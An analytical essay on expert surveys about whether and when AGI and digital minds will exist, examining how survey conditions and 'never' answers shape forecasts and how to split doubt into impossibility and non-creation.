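In January 2011, participants in a conference on machine intelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute filled in a short questionnaire. Its first question, quoted in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), begins "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and could also answer "never". *Machine Intelligence Survey* counts two of the 35 responses (6%) as implying that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. But respondents were only invited to say that the milestone "will never be reached", and someone who expects a permanent ban might also say that.

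Alexander Kruel used a similar condition when he interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he usually asked them to assume "beneficial political and economic development" and that no global catastrophe halted progress. He then asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics and other work. The median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

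Kruel's first assumption is hard to apply. It probably rules out an economic collapse that ends funding, but whether it rules out a ban on AGI depends on the expert. One who thinks AGI is dangerous may regard a ban as a beneficial political development and so still allow for it in her forecast, while one who thinks AGI will cure diseases would read the assumption as excluding a ban. AI Impacts summarises the condition as "business as usual", but that is a different assumption, because ordinary politics includes plenty of harmful decisions. The medians also cover only experts who answered fully in numbers. They omit anyone who replied in words that AGI would never happen, so the interviews can't be used to estimate the share of experts who hold that view.

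The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. The people invited came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". For each of the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, they chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

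Two people (1.2% of the sample) ticked "never" at 10%, seven (4.1%) at 50% and 28 (16.5%) at 90%. These percentages are shares of respondents, not average probabilities that HLMI will never arrive. Someone who ticks "never" at 90% thinks the probability of HLMI will always stay below 90%, so she puts the probability that it never arrives above 10%. She may still think HLMI is very likely. If everyone who ticked the box at a lower level also ticked it at the higher ones, and everyone else chose years, the sample divides as follows.

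| Levels at which the person ticked "never" | Respondents | Implied never-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 (83.5%) | 10% or less |
| 90% only | 21 (12.4%) | Between 10% and 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 (2.9%) | Between 50% and 90% |
| All three | 2 (1.2%) | Above 90% |

The average probability of "never" would be about 4% if everyone were at the bottom of their range and about 18% if everyone were at the top. Both figures are slightly too high if anyone ticked "never" because they expected HLMI after the year 5000.

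Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the mean year for a 90% chance of HLMI, 2183, comes only from people who thought the chance would reach 90% at some point. If the median of 2075 also excludes them, it is too early for the whole sample. If the 28 people who answered "never" were placed after everyone else, the median would be roughly the 85th date in order instead of the 71st.

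A fair comparison with AI@50 uses the 50% level, because a person who picks "never" from a list of periods presumably thinks it at least as likely as any other answer, and often more likely than not. On that basis, the share answering "never" fell from 41% to 4.1%. The assumption about science cannot explain much of this fall unless a large part of the AI@50 audience expected a catastrophe to prevent AI forever. The easier target is a better explanation, since carrying out most human professions requires much less than reproducing every aspect of intelligence. The difference in samples must matter as well.

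#### The respondents' own reasons

In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, J. Mark Bishop wrote that the questions forced him to answer "never" and "zero". He expected machines to match people in some narrow fields, but he thought that combining these fields would take a "holistic" understanding that he could not imagine an algorithm having. He referred to both Dreyfus and Searle, but because HLMI is defined by performance, only Dreyfus's kind of argument could support an answer of "never".

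Thomas Dietterich, who later contributed to the AAAI report, could not see what incentives there would be to create HLMI with broad capabilities for action, and expected people to give machines very little permission to act on their own. An anonymous respondent hoped that people would give up on HLMI as most of them had given up on holidays on the Moon. Neither a lack of demand, a reluctance to grant machines autonomy nor a loss of interest is a "major negative disruption" to science, so the condition does not exclude these reasons. It is not clear whether either respondent ticked "never" at any level, but both could have done so while following the instructions.

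Another respondent, Benjamin Kuipers, thought that "unknown unknowns" mattered most. He took Gödel's theorem as an example of how apparently unstoppable progress can meet an obstacle from an unexpected direction, though he did not consider the theorem a barrier to AI. A person who assigns a few per cent probability to such a discovery cannot say whether it would show AGI to be impossible or merely too hard.

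Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. He wanted separate answers for those who doubted that anyone would achieve it and those who were convinced that nobody would. He suggested this for the first question, which listed research approaches that might contribute to HLMI and already included the option "No method will ever contribute to this aim". About 30 people (17.8%) ticked that option. Yet only two people ticked "never" at 10%, so nearly all of the 30 must have given HLMI at least a 10% chance by some year. Taken literally, their answers mean that HLMI might well exist although no method would ever contribute to it. They may have meant that no single method would be decisive, or they may have read the list carelessly. Either way, it would be a mistake to count them as people who think HLMI is impossible.

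### "Feasibility, not adoption"

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run the largest surveys of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports results from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, who had all recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in a leading journal. Under the surveys' definition, which is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, they also had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.

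"Feasibility, not adoption" clearly excludes refusal to use the machines. If hospitals refused to use robot surgeons that were better than human ones, this would not count against HLMI. How respondents should treat a law against the research itself is less clear. If governments stopped the research in 2030 and nobody ever learned how to build HLMI, it would not be feasible in 2050 either. Respondents could treat such a law as a disruption to science and ignore it, but those who approve of the law might not call the disruption negative. Cost can also still be a reason for "never", because the machines have to work "more cheaply" than people.

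The same surveys give a clearer instruction for 39 individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that passes for Taylor Swift's. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would. This rules out lack of interest and refusal to do the work as reasons for answering "never", at least for the final year of work.

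#### What happens to a "never"

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has no "never" option for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half of the respondents saw three blank boxes for the number of years until the probability of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Some typed "never" or "infinity" in such boxes anyway. Grace and colleagues converted these answers to numbers. In 2022 they used the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. They dropped incomplete answers, which would have excluded anyone who left the 90% box blank because they would never be that confident.

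The other half of the respondents gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. These respondents could not express "never", because someone who expects HLMI in 60 years and someone who thinks it impossible could both answer 0% three times.

The analysis then removes whatever is left of the never-probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution gets as close to 100% as one likes if one waits long enough:

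P(HLMI by year t) → 1 as t → ∞

The model treats every respondent as certain that HLMI will be feasible eventually, and represents a sceptic as someone who expects it extremely late. This is a reasonable way to estimate dates in this century, but nobody can calculate the probability of "never" from the averaged curve. Sceptics still make the combined forecast later. If a tenth of the respondents answered "never" at every level, the other nine-tenths would have to average about 56% before the combined forecast reached 50%.

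The questionnaire also had an optional box where respondents could write which considerations were important to their answers. A researcher could look there to find out why someone typed "never", though a busy respondent may well have left it empty.

#### The gap between tasks and occupations

In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents answered about "full automation of labour", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. HLMI and full automation should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions included the instruction about feasibility and adoption, but only the HLMI question included the assumption about science.

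Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and mention the missing assumption as one possibility. Its effect would have to be large. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation an 80% chance by 2116 if science continues undisturbed. Without the assumption, her forecast would fall to 50% only if she saw a 37.5% chance that a disruption prevents automation before then, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Some researchers may be that pessimistic about the next hundred years, but probably not enough to move the average by seven decades.

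The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Respondents in the second group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. After this, they could hardly give an early date for all occupations together. The HLMI question did not prompt anyone to look for the hardest case. Respondents picturing a surgeon may also have thought about patients and hospital boards, and so taken adoption into account despite the instruction.

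The phrase "could be built" should have made the forecast earlier, because it counts a machine that people know how to make but have not made. It therefore excludes a lack of buyers and a refusal to build as reasons for "never" more clearly than the HLMI question does. Respondents still gave a later date than they did for HLMI. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the exact wording to decide which reasons a "never" includes.

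### Two recent examples

The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach in the first wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), published in November 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and told the panel to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". It explained that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep AI from being used for tasks it could do. A capability counted as achieved if some AI system could perform it reliably at a computing cost no higher than the 2025 salary of a suitable human professional.

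The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, so a rule against using AI makes no difference to them, but a rule against training it does, because a system has to exist before it can have a capability. The panel could not answer "never" or "none of these" and had to choose the scenario that would match best. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible would probably favour the slow scenario, as would someone who expects AGI in 2035.

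The panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than giving the probability of each scenario directly. Their average predictions were 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. A member who was 99% sure that about 30% of her colleagues would choose the slow scenario should still have answered 30%. The Institute changed its report in December 2025 to make clear that the figures were predicted shares of the panel.

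The AI Futures Project, the research group that proposed restraining superintelligence until 2040, uses a much stronger condition. Its 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes restraint, a catastrophe that halts research and, on a natural reading, any shortage of money or interest. The group can therefore publish early dates for advanced AI while campaigning to postpone it. The dates describe what would happen if nobody slowed the work down, so they don't tell a reader who expects governments to intervene when advanced AI will arrive.

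### What remains when other reasons are gone

The table shows which reasons each question excludes. It leaves out impossibility and technical difficulty, because both remain open in every row.

| Question | Does not pay | Restraint | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Open | Open | Open |
| Baum and colleagues, with extra funding | Partly excluded: research has money, but customers may be lacking | Open | Open |
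| AGI-11, 2011 | Open | Open | Open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Open | Open | Excluded |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | Partly excluded | Depends on whether a ban is "beneficial" | Excluded |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Open | Unclear for a ban on research, otherwise open | Excluded |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Partly excluded: demand does not matter, but cost does | Excluded for bans on use, unclear for bans on research | Excluded |
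| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | Partly excluded: demand does not matter, but cost does | Excluded for bans on use and on building, open for bans on research | Open |
| LEAP, first wave, 2025 | Partly excluded: demand does not matter, but cost does | Excluded for bans on use, open for bans on training | Open |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Respondents who set aside money, politics and disaster and still answer "never" do not necessarily think AGI is impossible in principle. The description of two "never" answers in the 2011 Oxford poll as implying impossibility looks like an inference from the answers alone, unless the two respondents said that they thought AGI was impossible.

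The inference fails even when the condition is as strong as the AI Futures Project's. With a payer guaranteed and nothing to stop the work, the chain still has two links:

P(never, given a payer and no stop) = 1 − P(possible) × P(know-how | possible)

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that machines cannot have general intelligence, and no other obstacle, would put the probability of "never" at 10%. So would one who is certain that AGI is possible but sees a 10% chance that nobody will ever work out how to build it. Someone convinced by the Ingenia theorem would give a far higher probability than either, although she believes that a suitable program exists. Asking them to assume that progress is "as fast as technically feasible" does not help to separate these views, because technically infeasible progress would not happen under that assumption either.

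For most of the other questions, a "never" answer is even weaker evidence that the respondent thinks AGI is impossible, because those questions exclude fewer of the other reasons for "never". Dietterich's doubt about incentives was compatible with everything Müller and Bostrom told him to assume.

Respondents may also ignore the conditions. Following them requires forecasting what would happen in a world the respondent may find unlikely, and many people probably just answer with what they actually expect to happen. Researchers could check this by giving the condition to a random half of the sample. If both halves gave the same answers, either the respondents ignored the condition or they thought the excluded events too unlikely to matter.

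A small effect would be hard to detect, however. Grace and colleagues randomised another feature of their questions, whether people supplied years or probabilities. The forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when people supplied years and 34 years away when they supplied probabilities. If a change that should make no difference can double the forecast wait, an analyst cannot safely attribute a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys to the reasons their questions exclude.

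Conditions also make it easy to read too much into a low probability of "never." Suppose a respondent gives "never" 10% when she has to assume that nobody stops the research. If she also gives a 30% chance that people will stop it for good, she would count as an optimist in the survey even though her overall probability that AGI will never exist is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37). To learn how much of her doubt is about whether AGI is possible, a researcher would have to ask about that separately, as Caviola and Saad did for digital minds.

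## Surveys that ask separately whether it is possible and whether it will happen

A few surveys have asked separately about possibility, but they asked about machine consciousness rather than AGI. The clearest case is Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), run in February and March 2025. They asked 67 experts how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle, that anyone will ever create them, and that the first ones will exist by each of five years up to 2100. Someone who thinks no computer could feel anything would give low answers to all of these questions, while someone who expects a permanent ban would give a high answer on possibility and a lower one on creation.

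### What the experts answered

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% | 86.4% |
| Will anyone ever create them? | 73% | 70.7% |
| Will the first ones exist by 2100? | 65% | 62.6% |

The most common answer on possibility was 100%, and only eight of the 66 people who answered the question on creation thought it less than 50% likely. Respondents did not have to assume undisturbed science or plentiful funding, so their answers could account for every kind of obstacle.

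Caviola and Saad recruited the experts through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, and organisations working on AI safety and policy, and they warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important are probably overrepresented. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and among the AI and policy experts, who together made up 36 of the 67 experts. It was 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so their figure is rough, but a sample with more of them might well have given lower averages.

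Respondents also explained their answers in writing. Some argued that what matters about a brain is how it functions, and that a machine could function the same way. Others relied on the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Some doubters questioned whether any computation is enough for experience, much as Searle used his Chinese room to question whether it is enough for understanding. Others suggested that experience may need living tissue. A theory nobody has thought of yet might also rule out digital minds.

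Respondents gave mostly practical reasons for whether digital minds would be created. They expected demand for artificial companions and uploaded copies of people, and thought that digital minds might arise as a by-product of work on more capable AI. Their reasons against creation included technical difficulty, regulation, and the possibility that AGI could be reached without creating digital minds. They also mentioned that people might not want obligations to the minds they made, and that a superintelligent AI might have no reason to make any. Another technical worry was that artificial systems acquire their abilities in a different order from animals, and so might lack some structure that consciousness requires. When respondents discussed dates, the obstacle they mentioned most often, by far, was a catastrophe that would happen first and prevent digital minds from being created.

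These comments do not show how much each reason contributed to the numbers. Caviola and Saad list a reason if at least one participant gave it. The version of the questionnaire they published before the survey began, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), has only one comment box for the whole opening group of questions. If they kept that layout, a comment about missing structures could have explained a respondent's answer on either possibility or creation, and the researchers had to decide which.

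### Dividing the doubt

On average, respondents gave a 37.4% probability (100 − 62.6) that no digital mind will exist by 2100. The three means divide this probability into parts.

| Outcome | Calculation | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are impossible | 100 − 86.4 | 13.6% |
| Possible, but nobody ever creates them | 86.4 − 70.7 | 15.7% |
| Someone creates the first ones after 2100 | 70.7 − 62.6 | 8.1% |

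The average probability that digital minds will never be created is 29.3%. Slightly more than half of that (15.7 points) is the probability that they are possible but nobody ever makes one, and the rest (13.6 points) is the probability that they are impossible. Someone who held these average views would give digital minds an 82% chance of being created if they are possible (70.7 / 86.4).

Subtracting means is legitimate because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences. If pᵢ is respondent i's probability that digital minds are possible, cᵢ is her probability that someone will create them, and n people answer both questions, then

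(1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ cᵢ = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)

Medians do not work this way. A median is the middle answer, and the person in the middle on one question may be at the bottom on another. Suppose that only three people answer:

| | Possible | Ever created | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mean | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
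| Median | 90% | 50% | 0 |

The means differ by 20 points, which is also the mean of the differences. The medians differ by 40 points, although Ben and Carla see no chance that digital minds are possible but never created. In the actual survey, subtracting the medians would give 10, 17 and 8 points, which happens to be close to the right answer. Those figures add up to 35, the doubt implied by the median for 2100, but they would do so even if each one were wrong, so the correct total doesn't show that the individual figures are right.

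### What could make the split wrong

The calculation compares answers across questions, so the same people have to answer all of them. Every question was optional, but 66 of the 67 experts answered the one on possibility and 66 answered the one on creation. Adding or removing one answer can shift a mean of 66 answers by at most about 1.5 points, so the missing answers are a minor concern for the 15.7-point figure.

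Each person's answers also have to be coherent. Her probability that someone will create digital minds cannot exceed her probability that they are possible, and her probability for 2100 cannot exceed her probability for all time. Someone who gives possibility 60% and creation 70% implies a probability of minus 10% for "possible but never created", which cancels part of another respondent's positive probability when the researchers average the answers. A later question can be used to look for such mistakes. In it, respondents divide 100% among the kinds of digital mind that might come first, and one option is that no digital mind will ever exist. A coherent respondent who gave creation 73% should put 27% on that option.

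The instructions may have distorted some answers. Caviola and Saad advised respondents who had several plausible futures in mind to focus on the middle one. A respondent who did so literally would ignore, for example, a 10% chance of human extinction, because humanity survives in the middle scenario. Their answer on creation would then be too high, and the share left for "possible but never created" too small. The many comments about catastrophe suggest that a good number of respondents considered it anyway.

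The ambiguity of "possible in principle" is harder to dismiss. Suppose a respondent is certain that digital minds involve no contradiction, but sees a 30% chance that the laws of nature rule them out and a 60% chance that they will be created. If she takes "possible" to mean logically possible, all 40 points of her doubt count as "possible but never created". If she takes it to mean possible under the laws of nature, 30 of those points count as "impossible" and only 10 as "possible but never created". Some respondents complained that the question did not specify which meaning was intended. If many respondents chose the logical one, 13.6% understates the share of doubt that concerns what the laws of nature allow.

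The definition of a digital mind also has to stay the same for both questions. Respondents were supposed to consider only minds whose capacity to be benefited or harmed is at least roughly that of a typical human. Some said this requirement lowered their probabilities for particular years. A respondent who applied it when estimating dates but forgot it when judging possibility might have counted a computer with the feelings of a mouse as proof that digital minds are possible, but not as the creation of one. Her answers would then overstate the probability that digital minds are possible but never created.

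These errors don't all push the result in the same direction, and we can't tell their size from the averages. The survey is good evidence that these experts' doubts that digital minds will be created did not come only from doubts that they are possible, but the exact split between 13.6 and 15.7 points is unreliable. The part due to doubts about possibility is probably larger among experts in general, because people who think digital minds are impossible had less reason to join a survey about them.

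### AI researchers and the American public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, from May 2024, that directly asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it is that AI systems with subjective experience will never exist. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their invitations mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so enthusiasts for machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. However, only about 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

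| Probability that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Middle half of the answers | 1% to 50% | 3% to 70% |

The researchers' mean is almost the same as the 29.3% from Caviola and Saad, but the answers were distributed very differently. The median never-probability was 10% among the researchers and 27% among the experts on digital minds. (Subtracting a single median from 100 is safe because it only reverses the order of the answers.) Half of the researchers thought "never" very unlikely, but at least a quarter gave it 50% or more, which pulled the mean up. The experts more often had moderate doubts. The close match between the means is probably a coincidence, since the questions also differed. Dreksler and colleagues asked only about AI and counted systems with any subjective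 experience, however slight. Caviola and Saad also counted brain simulations.

About half of the researchers also gave a probability that such a system would exist by 2100, with a mean of 61.1%. The mean probability that it would never exist was 28.7%, which leaves about 10% for a first appearance after 2100. The medians, 70% by 2100 and 10% for never, would leave 20%. The remaining researchers had to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance and could not answer "never", so anyone who thought it more likely than not that the system would never exist could not accurately give a year for a 50% chance.

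This survey does not show how much of the probability that respondents gave to "never" comes from the chance that AI systems with subjective experience are impossible. Dreksler and colleagues invited all respondents to write why such a system would or would not exist, but their main results do not break that probability down by reason, and they plan to leave the written answers out of the data they share. Their closest question to one about possibility alone asked the researchers, yes or no, whether it was possible that AI systems able to feel pain and suffering would one day exist. A researcher who thinks such systems are possible, but is certain that people will refuse to build them, could reasonably answer either way.

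The two groups may well have different reasons for their answers. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. If people who want developers to hold back also tend to expect that they will, this could explain part of the higher probability the public gave to such systems never existing. But members of the public may also be more inclined to think that machines cannot feel, which would fit the numbers equally well.

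### Contradictory answers about "could" and "will"

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveys American adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the main 2023 survey, which asked 1,169 people whether AI could ever be sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences. Of these, 38.2% said yes, 38.0% were not sure, and 23.8% said it could never be. The same people were also asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient. They could enter a number, say it had already happened, or say it never would, and only 10.0% chose "never".

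These answers cannot all be consistent. The 23.8% of the sample who said AI could never be sentient should also have answered "never" to the question about dates. Even if everyone who answered "never" had ruled sentience out, about 14% of the sample, more than half of those who ruled it out, must have given a date or said that AI was already sentient. Subtracting the share who said "impossible" from the share who said "never", as in the calculation for digital minds, would give minus 13.8% for "possible but never created".

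Anthis and colleagues caution against comparing the two questions, partly because the one about dates had no "not sure" option. That explains why undecided people gave dates, but not why people who had ruled sentience out did, since they could have answered "never". The wording "if you had to guess" may have encouraged people to give a number, and some may have used "could never" loosely to mean "I doubt it". Experts are presumably more careful, but these results are a good reason to check each person's answers before subtracting one average from the other.

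In a 2020 survey, the website PhilPapers asked philosophers whether future AI systems are conscious, but not how likely anyone was to build a conscious system, or when. Dreksler and colleagues cite this question as earlier evidence that philosophers take the possibility of conscious AI seriously.

### Why the split does not carry over to AGI

The 13.6% and 15.7% for digital minds can't be used as estimates for AGI, because the main doubts about whether digital minds are possible concern subjective experience, which a performance definition of AGI does not require. Someone who believes that only living tissue can feel pain may still be quite sure that a computer could one day do a lawyer's work. When Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds would come before AGI, several of the experts wrote that economically valuable tasks do not require subjective experience, and one thought that people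 are "much more lost" in understanding experience than in understanding intelligence.

These doubts would also apply to AGI for anyone who thinks a machine must have subjective experience to do the work. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share of respondents who thought experience was necessary.

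| Task | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Serving as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Passing fair sentences as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Developing an important new scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Accumulating great wealth through financial decisions | 10% | 20% |

None of the 13 tasks had a majority of researchers saying that it required experience, but the minorities are large. For these people, a proof that computers cannot have experiences would also prove that computers cannot do everything AGI has to do. But someone who is unsure whether AGI needs experience has less reason to doubt AGI on these grounds than to doubt digital minds. Suppose she sees a 14% chance that digital minds are impossible and a 25% chance that AGI would need subjective experience. If she treats the two as independent, she gets only a 3.5% chance that AGI is impossible for that reason (0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035).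 She might also have reasons unrelated to experience, such as the Gödel argument.

Answers to another question also suggest that researchers have fewer doubts about intelligence than about subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked when an AI system would be more likely than not to have each of eight capacities, and offered 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". With these options numbered from 1 to 4, the researchers averaged 2.36 for subjective experience and 1.72 for intelligence, described as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. The answers on intelligence had a standard deviation of 0.68, which together with the mean implies that at most about 8% chose "never" (0.68² / (0.68² + 2.28²), where 2.28 is the distance from the mean to "never"). This ability is much less demanding than AGI, though, so the share who would answer "never" for AGI could be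 higher.

The share for "possible but never created" does not carry over to AGI either. Some of the experts pointed out that companies have much stronger incentives to build AGI than to build machines that feel. Worries about obligations to a new kind of being also apply less to a machine that has no experiences. But AGI faces public opposition too. In a supplementary AIMS survey in 2023, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, compared with about 69% who supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. A catastrophe that ends civilisation would prevent both, but it is less likely to happen in time to prevent whichever would come sooner.

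The digital minds survey puts a lower limit on the experts' average probability that AGI will ever exist. They gave a mean probability of 70.7% to digital minds ever existing and 30.7% to digital minds arriving before AGI. If digital minds arrive, but not before AGI, then AGI must exist, so the average probability of AGI ever existing is at least about 40% (70.7 − 30.7). This holds only if respondents did not assume in their answers that digital minds will exist, and at least one was unsure whether to assume this. Even if it holds, the average probability that AGI will never exist could be anything from zero to about 60%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

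### No comparable survey of AGI

No survey appears to have asked the same people both whether AGI is possible in principle and whether it will ever exist, though a small or little-known one may have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes expert surveys as a way to ask for the probabilities or dates of milestones, and most of them do this. The supplementary AIMS survey asked when the first AGI would exist, and the median answer was two years, excluding those who said never. The question about whether AI could ever be sentient went to a different sample and was not about AGI. Cybernews asked researchers whether AGI can be achieved, but someone who answers yes may still expect that nobody will achieve it.

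In one poll that Müller and Bostrom reprint, 19 voters (21%) chose "never (we will never understand enough)". This answer is easier to interpret than a plain "never" because it attributes the outcome to a lack of understanding. But voters who expected a ban or a catastrophe to prevent AGI had no "never" option that fit their view, and may have chosen this one anyway.

Adding the two questions to an existing survey of AGI would cost little, but the wording would need care. The question on possibility should be about what the laws of nature allow, and should specify either digital computers or any artificial device, because a follower of Penrose would consider AGI impossible on a digital computer but perhaps possible on another device. The question on whether AGI will be built should be unconditional, so that the difference between the two answers includes the chance that a catastrophe prevents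 it.

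## Forecasts that ask for reasons or for each step

Researchers can learn why someone doubts that AGI will exist by asking her to explain her forecast or to estimate how likely each necessary step is. Forecasters have used both methods for AGI or something close to it. So far they have learned more about practical obstacles than about whether AGI is possible in principle.

### What the LEAP panel's other 20% can contain

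LEAP, the expert panel whose first wave concerned capabilities and not adoption, took up AGI itself in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

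- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, with performance in 2025 as the standard.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) both gave 80%. If a majority agrees before 2100, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

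These dates leave out cases where no majority agrees. Multiplying the probabilities for these dates by 80% to account for those cases gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that the overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s.

It would be a mistake to treat the other 20% as a never-probability, because it covers several outcomes in which AGI exists.

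| What happens before 2100 | Does AGI by a performance definition ever exist? |
|---|---|
| AGI turns out to be impossible in principle | No |
| Researchers do not work out how to build it | Perhaps later |
| A ban or a catastrophe prevents it | Perhaps later |
| A system can do the work but costs ten times as much as people | Yes |
| A government or company has such a system and does not sell it | Yes |
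| A system meets both conditions, but half the panel disagrees | Yes |

If a lawyer costs $100 an hour, LEAP's cost limit allows the machine to cost $500, which few law firms would pay. High running costs are therefore a weaker reason for doubt here than in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, where machines had to work more cheaply than people. Bans on sales are a stronger reason for doubt, because LEAP requires AGI to be commercially available. A law that allowed research but prohibited sales would prevent AGI under LEAP's definition, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore such restrictions.

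Relying on the panel's opinion adds another source of doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, so to make forecasts for most of the century, respondents have to imagine a panel that may no longer exist. A panelist who is certain that AGI is coming might still answer only 90% because she expects her colleagues to argue about the definition. The question at least avoids the first wave's problem with predicted shares, because a panelist who is sure that 60% of the panel will agree that AGI exists should now answer 100%.

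The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress, which would make the part of the 20% due to late arrival too large. They forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests earlier dates, though one benchmark is weak evidence about the rest of the century.

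In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. An obstacle that blocks AGI until 2040, such as a shortage of electricity, may only delay it. The next wave covered catastrophes. The Institute could check whether panelists who think a catastrophe is likely also give AGI a lower probability, because 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves, and many of them presumably answered the ninth. This would help measure one practical reason for doubting that AGI will be built, but the remaining doubt would still combine the belief that AGI is impossible with all other reasons.

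### Reasons without probabilities

LEAP panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. It also reports that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If this also holds for AGI, the median of 80% combines the views of people who are nearly certain with those of people who have serious doubts.

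Written reasons can show why forecasters doubt AGI, but they rarely come with probabilities. If a panelist writes that regulation or a lack of new ideas could prevent AGI, readers can't tell whether regulation accounts for one percentage point of her doubt or fifteen. Counting how many people mention each reason doesn't solve this, because some reasons are easier to write down than others. A busy respondent may write "governments may ban it" but leave out a doubt about whether computation is enough for thought, which would take at least a paragraph to explain.

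Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* reports a survey that put more weight on reasons. Its author, David Wood, ran it as a Delphi survey, in which participants read one another's comments and can then revise their answers. They chose a date by which AGI would be 50% likely, assuming no global disaster prevented it, or could choose "AGI will never exist". Wood defined AGI by performance, so Searle's argument was no reason to choose that option.

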